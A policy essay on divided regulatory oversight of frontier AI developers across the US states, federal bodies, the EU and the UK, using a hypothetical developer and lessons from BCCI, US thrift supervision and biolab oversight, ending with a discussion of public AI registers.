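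Congress could spread these powers further. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model in an emergency. Crowell & Moring also describe a kill switch bill that Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to lead the testing and verification of models. If all three proposals became law, two cabinet secretaries could each order Northmere to switch off its model, on different grounds and with no clear rule about which had to act first.

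The EU divides the work mainly by product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, in general, the systems that a company builds on its own model. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in their countries, supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise Northmere's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise Tarnbrook's hospital tool, which runs on another company's model. If the national authority can't finish an investigation without information about the underlying model, and has tried and failed to get it, it can ask the AI Office. The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

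Within each country, the work is also divided by sector, since the financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk AI at banks. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. The delay has done less harm than it might have, because most of these authorities' work will come from the high-risk rules, which do not start until December 2027. From then on, a patient in a country without a working authority would have rights under the AI Act but no local body to enforce them.

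The UK has no register of frontier developers and relies on sector regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles, such as safety and fairness, under their existing powers. The Financial Conduct Authority looks at banks' use of AI, and the medicines regulator looks at AI in medical devices. The four regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications meet in a joint forum on digital markets, but the forum cannot overrule any of them. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation but cannot license or punish those developers. Had the hospital incident happened in London, the health authorities could have questioned the hospital and the data protection regulator could have asked about patients' records, but neither would have had general responsibility for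 how Northmere trains and contains its models.

### What a second authority adds

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued against the common view among administrative reformers that giving two agencies the same job simply wastes money. He observed that engineers duplicate important parts on purpose so that a machine can keep working when one breaks. A government with no duplication depends on every office doing its job every time.

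A second authority can catch violations that the first one misses. Suppose that companies commit 100 violations and one authority catches 70% of them. If a second authority works just as well, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it catches 70% of the remaining 30, which is 21, so together they catch 91. In general, two independent authorities that each catch a share *p* of violations together catch a share 1 − (1 − *p*)². The percentages in this example are invented, since nobody has measured how many violations AI regulators catch.

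Even in this best case, if the second authority costs as much as the first and finds only 21 new violations, each one costs more than three times as much to find as those the first authority found. That would be too much to spend on catching late paperwork, but probably worth it for catching the theft of a dangerous model.

The calculation also assumes that officials work equally hard whether or not somebody else is watching, but each authority may relax because the other exists. If each one's detection rate falls to 45%, the first misses 55 of 100 violations and the second finds about 25 of those. Together they catch roughly 70, so the government pays for two authorities but catches only about as many violations as one diligent authority would alone. If the rates fall further, a single diligent authority would do better.

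Jacob Gersen, a law professor, examined such incentives in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). He pointed out that a legislature decides separately whether to give power to one agency or several, and whether to cover all the conduct in question or leave some of it to nobody. A legislature can create overlap deliberately, because agencies that compete may reveal more and stray less from what it wanted. But an agency that gets little credit for shared work also has a reason to leave it to others. Whether agencies compete or leave the work to others depends on budgets, publicity and careers as well as on the statute. For example, an elected attorney general may be keener than an appointed official to sue a famous AI company.

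Landau's analogy with machines also requires that the duplicates can fail separately. Two brakes that share one hydraulic line will both fail when the line bursts. AI regulators often depend in the same way on the company's own report. Suppose Northmere and other developers disclose 72 of their 100 violations in their filings and conceal the rest, and each authority reads the filings and recognises 70 of those 72. The second authority can find at most two more, and the other 28 stay hidden no matter how many authorities read the filings.

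Most situations will fall between these extremes. If each authority catches 70% of cases and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, so that they quite often miss the same ones, together they catch about 80%. At a correlation of 0 the figure is 91%, and at 1 it is 70%. A legislature that wants a second authority to be useful should therefore pay more attention to its sources of information than to its powers. New York's attorney general adds information by hearing from employees, and CAISI does so by testing models itself. California's emergency office adds less to what New York knows if Northmere sends both states the same account of an incident.

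Adding a second authority also increases the number of false accusations. If each authority wrongly pursues 5% of innocent companies, and their mistakes are independent, almost 10% will face at least one unjustified case. Requiring both to agree before acting cuts that to 0.25%, but they would then act on only 49% of real violations. One sensible compromise is to let either authority open an investigation but require both to agree on steps that are hard to reverse, such as ordering a company to delete a model. Emergencies would need an exception with a short time limit.

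Besides cost, the most common complaint about overlap is that no one can be held responsible when nothing happens. A recent export case partly fits this complaint. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company they suspected of smuggling restricted chips, until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026. Lawmakers criticised the Commerce Secretary for not acting sooner, while his department said it had followed proper procedure. Both could be right, because a department can follow its procedure exactly by handing a case over and still leave no one in particular responsible for the delay that follows.

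Freeman and Rossi doubted that merging agencies would often solve such problems. Congress seldom agrees to a merger, and a merger can move the overlap inside one large department without removing it. They preferred to make agencies coordinate through written agreements, joint rules and pressure from the White House. Their examples included the two agencies that regulate American cars. One sets fuel economy standards and the other limits greenhouse gas emissions. Because those emissions come mostly from burning fuel, the agencies wrote a joint rule that manufacturers could meet with a single fleet of cars.

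New York could do something similar without new legislation. DIGIT and the attorney general could sign a public agreement setting out which kinds of report DIGIT will always pass on, how soon, and who leads when both have an interest. For the hospital incident, the agreement might have DIGIT handle the technical questions and the attorney general investigate whether Northmere misled anyone. It could also require whichever office drops a case to tell the other in writing, so that fewer cases are lost between them. This would take little effort, but how well the agreement worked would depend on the staff who carried it out.

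### Whether federal law should override the states

The most heated American dispute over dividing the work is about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A pre-emption clause can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states add requirements but not weaken the federal ones.

The Trump administration began by pressuring the states directly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, CSIS recounts, advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither step repeals a state law, since the task force still has to persuade judges and a state can forgo the money. Governor Hochul signed New York's Act on 19 December, eight days after the order.

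Supporters of pre-emption reasonably point out that a model trained in one state can do harm in all fifty, and that the federal government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. Companies also dislike following several sets of rules on one subject, though the rules differ less than this complaint suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's final amendments brought its law into line with California's, and Crowell & Moring think that these two laws and Illinois's now amount to a de facto national standard. The main remaining differences are the deadlines, New York's register and Illinois's compulsory audits.

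CSIS argues that Congress should treat the states as test beds and learn from them. That is sensible, and it is also a reason for Congress not to settle the rules before anyone knows whether a register or an audit catches more problems.

In Congress, this dispute now centers on the FRONTIER Act bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it to pre-empt only state AI laws less stringent than its own provisions. The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Its earlier clause did not spare stricter state laws in this way. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

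"Less stringent" is hard to apply when each law is stricter in a different respect. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required them to hire an auditor every year. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline but doesn't require an audit. A judge who compared the two laws clause by clause would keep New York's deadline, but one who compared them as a whole might decide that the federal law was stricter and strike down the state's. New York's duty to register would probably survive a clause-by-clause floor if federal law had no register of its own, but it probably wouldn't survive a ceiling that covered frontier safety in general. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the state duties it means to keep.

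OpenAI has proposed a different route, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt nationally the requirements that the California, New York and Illinois laws share, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also give CAISI a permanent role and require annual outside audits of large developers, which only Illinois's law requires among the three. Congress would pre-empt state laws on the same frontier risks, but states would keep responsibility for other subjects, such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education. OpenAI would eventually have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, though "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI could not finish an evaluation in time, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release its model without penalty.

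The plan's weak point is its timing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that Congress can displace state laws with a single vote, while the methods for measuring severe risks, the qualified assessors and a fully equipped CAISI would take years to build. Until then, the state rules would be gone without a working federal replacement. The institute cites the precedent of a law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report four years after Congress passed it.

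Congress could reduce this danger by making pre-emption conditional. Each state duty would lapse only after an independent official had certified that the matching federal duty was in operation. New York's recognition clause for incident reports already works on this principle, and it restores the state rule if the federal one weakens. The clause covers only incident reports, but a legislature could write similar ones for safety frameworks or audits.

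Congress can also decide separately who writes the rules and who enforces them, though the dispute tends to treat these as one question. Most of the costs that companies complain about come from having several rulebooks. The gain from 70 to 91 violations in the example above comes from adding a second enforcer with its own evidence, which doesn't require a second rulebook. The federal law on children's online privacy displaces inconsistent state rules but lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal standard, normally after notifying the Federal Trade Commission. A similar law for frontier AI would let Northmere follow one definition and file one report, with a copy to each state concerned. If Congress wrote the pre-emption clause narrowly enough, state attorneys general would also keep their general consumer protection laws, which several have already used to sue AI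 companies over harmful chatbots.

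## How divided oversight has failed in other industries

The laws that divide AI oversight are too new to have much of a record. Banks and laboratories have answered to several authorities at once for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results.

### BCCI, a bank with no real home

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in more than 60 countries until July 1991, when regulators closed it after its auditors reported massive fraud. Its founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, ran it from London but incorporated its two main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The Luxembourg company had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman company had 63 in 28, a Treasury minister told MPs (Hansard, 1992). Other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 more offices.

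Each supervisor had some reason to regard BCCI as another's responsibility. Luxembourg's authority had legal power over the holding company and one of its two banks, but neither did much business there. The Cayman Islands, where the other bank was based, attracted banks by regulating them lightly. The Bank of England treated BCCI as foreign, and the Banking Act 1979 allowed the Bank to accept a foreign supervisor's assurance about the management of a bank based mainly abroad. It accepted Luxembourg's, although BCCI's principal place of business was in the UK by June 1980, according to the chronology in the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001). In the United States, individual states licensed BCCI's branches, and the Federal Reserve had little power over them. Until 1987 two audit firms divided the work, so neither checked the whole group.

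Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown investigated the affair for the US Senate. *The Regulators*, a chapter of their 1992 report, quotes John Heimann, a former head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), on how dishonest owners exploit such divisions. Some Americans owned both a state-chartered and a nationally chartered bank and moved assets between them to improve their examination results. An owner with $50 million of bad loans could transfer them to his second bank before examiners visited the first, then move them back before other examiners visited the second, so that both teams saw clean books. The agencies ended this practice by coordinating their examinations, without having to merge.

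The authorities together knew a good deal about BCCI. As New York's bank supervisor in the 1970s, Heimann had kept it out of the state because it had no central regulator and no accounts covering the whole group. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy an American banking company, later renamed First American, after they and their lawyers falsely assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. The OCC had reports suggesting that BCCI used front men to buy American banks, but by mistake it didn't pass them on to the Federal Reserve. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA told the Treasury Department about BCCI's ownership of First American, but the Treasury didn't tell the Federal Reserve either.

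In the spring of 1990, while trying to arrange a rescue of BCCI, the Bank of England deliberately withheld details of BCCI's lending against First American's shares, even though the Federal Reserve had asked for them. Kerry and Brown estimated that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. But better communication would not have solved everything. The Federal Reserve failed to follow up properly on important information that American tax investigators gave it in early 1989.

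BCCI's supervisors tried to cooperate. From May 1988, according to Hansard (1991), they met as a "college" to monitor the group. They discussed its structure at length, but none took responsibility for the whole bank. In June 1990 Luxembourg's authority admitted that it could no longer supervise BCCI effectively and gave the bank 12 to 15 months to leave. The Cayman supervisor said that BCCI's Cayman company would then have to leave too.

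Kerry and Brown concluded that the regulators might never have acted without Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, whose criminal investigation alerted the Federal Reserve to the secret loans and threatened BCCI with indictment. Morgenthau had no duty to supervise banks and was not trying to protect a rescue of BCCI. Divided authority helped BCCI hide, but it also let an outsider bring a case when the supervisors hesitated.

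The British government asked a judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, to examine the UK authorities' part. His *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992) found that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, according to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1992). Bingham thought that if the Bank couldn't find out how a group did its business, it was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". He also thought it had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act", according to the extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI*. On this account, the Bank's main problem was how it used its powers. But Bingham was more likely to emphasise this because the government had not asked him to judge foreign supervisors. He also sat in private and couldn't compel witnesses, as the House of Lords later pointed out.

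The reforms addressed both problems. Congress passed a law in 1991 to close the gap in federal oversight of foreign banks' branches. A European directive of April 1992 extended consolidated supervision to banks' parent companies within the European Community. Under consolidated supervision, one authority assesses the risks of a whole banking group. According to the Bank of England, Britain planned an explicit power to refuse or close a bank solely because nobody could supervise it effectively. Britain also planned to require auditors by law to report relevant information to the regulator.

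The international rules were more detailed. Under the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), a capable authority in the bank's home country must supervise the whole group. That authority and the host country's must both consent before the bank opens an office abroad, and each must be able to gather information there. If the home authority falls short and isn't working to improve, the host should keep the bank out or supervise the local business itself. An authority that doesn't object to the usual division of responsibilities counts as having accepted its share, so it can't later claim that it thought the other was in charge. The standards proved hard to apply, and the Basle Committee's *The Supervision* (1996) sets out a working group's 29 recommendations for overcoming the problems.

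### Banks that chose their supervisor

The bank BCCI avoided supervision by making it hard to tell which authority was responsible for it. Some American banks before 2008 could instead pick a different supervisor by changing the type of charter they held. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that mostly make home loans. Fees from the firms they supervised funded both agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to explain the 2008 crisis, pointed out that the agencies' budgets therefore grew with the number of firms that chose them.

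The OTS's income depended on the size of the firms it supervised as well as their number. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, the office based each firm's fees on the size, condition and complexity of its portfolio. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue, so its departure alone could have forced job cuts. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that both agencies came to see banks as customers and hesitated to do anything that might make them switch. The incentive it describes was real, although the centre campaigns for borrowers and was arguing for a new consumer agency.

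Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched regulators in March 2007, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. In *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping*, a comment on a Washington Post investigation, the economist Dean Baker attributes the move to a wish for less scrutiny of its lending. A thrift charter also suited a company that mostly made home loans, so the switch alone doesn't prove the motive. The case shows that a firm could leave its regulator, but the switch can't explain most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had already made many of its worst loans under its earlier supervisors.

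Washington Mutual's case shows more clearly how the OTS used its powers. From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious faults in the bank's lending, appraisals and risk management. The bank promised to correct them but didn't, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits, also had the power to examine it, but the OTS resisted and at times impeded those examinations.

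The OTS also supervised the insurance group AIG, because AIG owned a savings bank, while state regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies. Neither dealt well with AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps. These contracts would pay out if securities, such as those based on mortgages, failed. The Commission found that AIG's senior managers didn't understand the terms and risks of $79 billion of these contracts tied to mortgages. John Reich, who headed the OTS, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability was. That month the government began a rescue of AIG, eventually committing about $180 billion.

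Unlike BCCI, AIG had one authority with formal responsibility for the whole group. But the OTS specialised in savings banks, and the danger came from a derivatives business that had little to do with AIG's small savings bank. Consolidated supervision is of little use if the supervisor doesn't understand the riskiest part of the group.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, divided its work among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and gave most consumer protection work to a new bureau. That removed one lenient regulator, but American banks can still choose between national and state charters, and the OCC is still funded by fees.

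### Laboratories that nobody counted

High-containment laboratories handle germs that can cause serious or fatal disease. The most secure, at biosafety level 4, handle germs that spread through the air and may have no treatment. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, universities, companies and government agencies in the United States built many more high-containment laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that level 4 laboratories had increased from 5 to 15, including at least one still being planned.

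The two main regulators, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, run the Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that work with listed germs and toxins. The list had 66 entries in March 2017, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*. Laboratories that used only unlisted germs were outside the programme. In 2007 the unlisted germs included the SARS virus and hantavirus, and The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps* noted that laboratories working with them didn't have to report mishaps.

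The two agencies therefore knew which laboratories they had registered, but no one had a full list of the others. None of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed in 2007 was responsible for tracking the total number of high-containment laboratories or judging their combined risk. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* reported that 1,362 level 3 laboratories were registered with the CDC by 2008. It contrasted the US with the UK, where laws helped the government track such work.

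Adding laboratories raises the overall risk of an escape even when each laboratory is safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that every laboratory has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious escape each year. With 500 laboratories, the annual chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 1,000 it is about 63%. Inspecting individual laboratories would not reveal this increase, because it comes from the number of laboratories, which no authority is responsible for monitoring.

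The programme also had problems with the laboratories it did oversee. Researchers sometimes kill a dangerous germ before sending it to a less secure laboratory, but they don't always kill all of it. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that nobody knew how many times this had happened between 2003 and 2015. A year later, GAO criticised the programme for a lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*. The programme is part of the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, and it inspects some of their own high-containment laboratories.

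Reform has been slow. GAO called for a national oversight strategy in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there was still no agency responsible for assessing how many laboratories the country needed. When GAO later urged eight departments to tighten their own policies, six generally agreed with all the recommendations and two replied that some needed no further action. In 2017, GAO was still drawing Congress's attention to the lack of an overseer. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to plan how to track "gain-of-function" research done without federal funding. Such research can make germs more dangerous, but it is only one type of experiment, and the laboratories themselves would remain uncounted even if the plan succeeded.

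### Where AI oversight could repeat these failures

BCCI's supervisors could not see the whole bank, and American states could face the same problem with an AI company. Suppose Northmere trains its models in Texas, tests them in Singapore and sells access from Ireland. New York and California would each rely largely on Northmere's own account of its work elsewhere. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Outside the EU, it has no equivalent of the Basle standards, because governments have not agreed who should supervise an AI company's worldwide operations. New York also could not adopt the banking rule against companies too opaque to supervise, because it registers developers but does not license them.

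Companies will find it harder to choose their supervisor under New York's law than Countrywide did. Northmere can't escape the law by moving its headquarters to Nevada if it keeps selling to New Yorkers, and the EU's rules similarly apply to products sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. DIGIT might worry about losing one of the large developers that pay for its scheme, but a developer could leave only by giving up the New York market.

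This kind of danger is greater under the FRONTIER Act bill. If very large developers can choose and pay the licensed verification organisation that assesses them, a strict assessor may lose business to a lenient one, much as the OTS risked losing a thrift. Smaller operators also shop around. Some financial advisers move between registers, and some trucking firms re-register under new names.

Some activity can also fall outside every authority's mandate. The list of dangerous germs worked rather like the 10^26 compute threshold in American AI laws, because officials knew about the laboratories it covered but not about the others. A company that distils Northmere's model cheaply may go unnoticed, like a laboratory with an unlisted virus. The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold is a partial safeguard, and California's yearly review of its definitions could also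 reveal some omissions. But a review depends on good information, and neither arrangement requires anyone to count the developers below the threshold. A brief annual estimate of their number and combined computing power would cost little and would avoid the mistake that GAO complained about for a decade.

Warnings may also stop at the office that first receives them. DIGIT may withhold an incident report from the attorney general, as the OCC and the Treasury failed to send what they knew about BCCI to the Federal Reserve. The EU's rule is firmer because the AI Office must answer national authorities' requests for information about a model by a deadline. But this helps only an authority that knows there is something to ask about. The OCC's reports on BCCI would have been most useful to someone at the Federal Reserve who didn't know they existed. To reach people in that position, the authority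 holding a warning must have a duty to share it without being asked.

Such a duty also requires legal permission to share confidential material. The Bank of England relied on secrecy laws when it tried to keep BCCI's troubles quiet, and after the collapse the British government sought changes to European rules to let supervisors exchange information more freely. An AI office that holds details of a model's security weaknesses will have better reasons for secrecy than the Bank had, and will therefore find it easier to justify telling nobody.

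### Would a single regulator have done better?

These three cases cannot show that divided oversight usually fails, because inquiries look into disasters, not into agencies that shared a job successfully. Single regulators have also failed, including Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). In 1998 the government moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to the body that became the FSA, which went on to supervise banks, insurers and investment firms together.

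One of those banks was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from the money markets. When the markets froze in 2007, it ran short of cash and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for handling the crisis, but the FSA alone was responsible for supervising Northern Rock beforehand. The FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008 that its supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weaknesses of their business model. Senior staff had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank. The FSA was not missing information held by another agency, and no rival regulator was competing for Northern Rock's fees. Parliament later abolished the FSA and, from 2013, split its work between two new authorities.

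The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly concluded that American regulators had plenty of power in many areas to protect the financial system and chose not to use it. The OTS's oversight of Washington Mutual fits that description well, since the agency had the findings and legal tools to act for five years. Merging the OTS with another agency would have helped only if the new managers had been more willing to enforce the rules.

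Still, the way Congress had divided the work probably made the OTS less willing to act. A sole regulator can be timid too, but it doesn't have to fear losing a bank's fees to a rival. No one can tell how much of the office's leniency came from this fear and how much from a sincere belief, common at the time, that banks could manage their own risks. A legislature can remove the fear by ending banks' choice of regulator or by funding the agencies with something other than bank fees.

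Divided supervision caused more of the harm at BCCI, and it made the bank hard to understand. The group had no consolidated accounts for years, and even a diligent official in Luxembourg had little power over branches on other continents. But a supervisor didn't need to understand the bank to refuse it a licence. Heimann recognised the danger from its structure alone in the 1970s and refused to let it in, and the Bank of England already had the powers to do the same in 1980.

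With the laboratories, the problem was a gap in the law rather than too many agencies sharing the job. No agency was responsible for high-containment laboratories that did not handle germs on the Select Agent Program's list. If Congress had merged the program's two halves in 2001, the new agency would have had the same list and would have known no more about those laboratories. Congress could have closed the gap by telling either agency to count every high-containment laboratory and giving it the power to ask for the information.

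Legislators who want a lead authority for AI would therefore have to give it enough power and staff to do the job. AIG had a lead authority whose director did not know what the group owed. A lead AI office would need the right to examine a whole company, including its foreign affiliates and the models it keeps for internal use, and enough engineers to understand what they find. New York's small new office could fall well short of that even if no other authority interferes with it.

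## What the public register records and who can see it

New York asks large frontier AI developers who owns them at the outset, in a disclosure statement they must file. This makes sense, given that BCCI concealed its ownership of American banks for years. Infobae reported that the state opened a portal for these filings on 10 November 2026.

### What New York asks for

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists what the form must contain. A developer must give its identity and every name it does business under, so that an official can connect a complaint about "Northmere Labs" with Northmere. It must also give the addresses of its principal place of business and each of its New York offices, but it need not list other sites outside the state.

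The ownership rules differ for privately held and publicly traded companies. A private developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, meaning whoever ultimately holds the stake, even if it is in another name. It also lists anyone who held that much in the previous five years, so an investor can't stay off the form by selling just before the company files. Suppose Northmere's founder owns 31%, a cloud computing company 18%, an investment fund 6% and a pension fund 4%, and a venture capital firm sold a 9% stake in 2025. Northmere would list all of them except the pension fund.

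A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, and most publicly traded companies have no such owner. If Northmere sold shares on the stock exchange, its founder, the cloud company and the investment fund would disappear from its next statement. American securities rules require most holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company to identify themselves, so an official could still find them outside the register.

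The two rules conflict when a private developer has a listed parent. If a listed technology group owned 80% of Northmere and a foreign investor owned 20%, the investor would appear under the private-company rule but not under the other rule. The statute doesn't specify which applies. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, also don't define "beneficially own". DIGIT could settle both points in its rules.

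The developer must also name three contacts. The first is responsible for answering questions from DIGIT and other government bodies, and the other two are backups if something goes wrong while the first is unavailable.

A statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if the reported information changes materially or the frontier model changes owners. Section 1428 doesn't define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one. The form also doesn't ask which models the company owns, so an official might not be able to tell from a renewed statement which model had changed owners.

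Finally, each developer pays a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. The statute calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the basis for dividing the cost. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, the only report of the figure. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the law will cover only a handful of companies. If six companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. If they split it by revenue and Northmere earned 4% of the total, Northmere would pay about $416,000.

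### What the published list leaves out

DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. The RAISE Act doesn't specify whether the list must include anything besides names. Contact details are the only information it bars DIGIT from publishing, so DIGIT could probably list owners and offices too. If it doesn't, a journalist could request the developers' disclosure statements under the state's freedom of information law. The Act exempts incident reports from that law but not disclosure statements, though DIGIT might still withhold parts of the statements under the general exceptions for privacy and trade secrets.

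Even a complete copy of Northmere's statement would not list its models, the compute used to train them, or any incidents or penalties. Some of this information is public elsewhere. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a report on its website with the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must explain any material change to its published safety framework within 30 days.

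No one is required to gather these documents in one place. A hospital manager who wants to compare three suppliers must find three websites, and the companies may have moved the pages. DIGIT could solve this cheaply by linking to the documents from its list and keeping dated copies.

The list also can't show who should have filed. Quillon and the exempt university researchers would be absent. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes a further exemption for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. A large developer that illegally failed to file would also be absent, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from the others. A customer may also take a company's presence on the list as official approval, when DIGIT has only received a form. A plain sentence at the top of the page explaining this would help.

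### Registers of models and of high-risk systems

A register of models would fill many of these gaps. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and others, proposes one that would record each model's size, training compute, general architecture and functions. It would also record the amount, type and origin of the training data, the hardware, the security standards protecting the model, and the methods and results of the developer's tests. Developers would file an entry before releasing a model to the public, then confirm or correct it twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones, which should reduce the paperwork.

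An official investigating the hospital incident would find no registry entry for Northmere's model, because it was for internal use only and developers would not have to register a model until they were about to release it. If there were an entry, the official would learn much more from it than from New York's form. New York's separate reports on internal use are better suited to the danger from internal models. To cover those models, a registry would need an earlier trigger, such as the start of extensive internal use.

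Much of the information in a proposed entry would also be valuable to competitors, so the proposal calls for the registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure" and for governments to run it with little outsourcing. The registry would be mainly for officials, unlike New York's list, which is mainly for the public and contains little that would help an official investigate a model.

Anyone can read most of the EU's database for high-risk AI systems. Providers enter their name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is available. The entry also shows whether the system is still on the market or the provider has recalled it. Public bodies that use the system add their own entries, which summarize their assessments of how it affects people's rights. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a secure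 section with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Records of tests in real-world conditions are also normally closed to the public.

General-purpose models are not in the database. If Tarnbrook sold European hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the tool would need an entry but the open model it is built on would not. The entry would not have to name the model either, so if researchers found a flaw in the model, officials could not simply search the database for every system built on it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a separate list of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

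In late 2026 the database is of little practical use, because providers don't have to fill it until the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

### Public, shared or held by one authority

Publishing information lets customers, researchers and journalists check a company's claims. It also helps officials, who can read a public page without legal permission or a secure channel. In the amending bill, New York's legislators found that the major developers' voluntary disclosures were not all consistent or sufficient, and judged that mandatory, standardised disclosure was necessary.

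The argument for publication is strongest for ownership information, which the companies already have and which doesn't help hackers. The main objection is privacy. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the public, because it interfered too much with owners' private lives. That rule covered almost every company in the EU, however small. Publishing the names and approximate stakes of large investors in a few powerful AI companies is a much smaller intrusion, as long as home addresses and identity documents stay with the authorities.

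The public needs only a range for compute. If Northmere's entry showed between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, readers would know that the American laws covered its model. The exact figure would help a rival estimate how efficiently Northmere trains, so it should go only to authorities that need it to apply a threshold. American export controls work similarly. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government has for decades published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

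De Mooy wants the same approach for the federal framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. The White House has decided not to publish that framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that nobody accepts secret tests for medicines or cars, but also suggests that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable and worth keeping private. Both points are reasonable, and they concern different information. The government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review without revealing what any model can do.

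Access to evaluation results should therefore vary by the type of information. The public should be able to read who tested a model, when, and for which dangers. Authorities with a role in the case should share the scores. The test questions and any dangerous answers should stay with the body that ran the test, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them, and a criminal could use the answers. It is harder to decide when to publish the overall conclusion. If the public were warned that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, customers would know about the danger, but would-be attackers would also learn which model to try. A short delay while the developer fixes the problem seems justified, but an indefinite delay would let the developer go on selling a model that officials knew to be dangerous.

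Information about security measures should be the most restricted. Customers can reasonably ask which security standard a developer follows and when someone last checked, but they don't need to know where it stores its model weights or which staff can access them. The authority may not need a copy of those details either, since its inspectors can read them at the developer's offices and record only their findings. A single file on how every leading developer guards its models would be a tempting target for spies. The laboratory regulators face a similar problem, and American law bars them from releasing many details of who holds dangerous germs and where.

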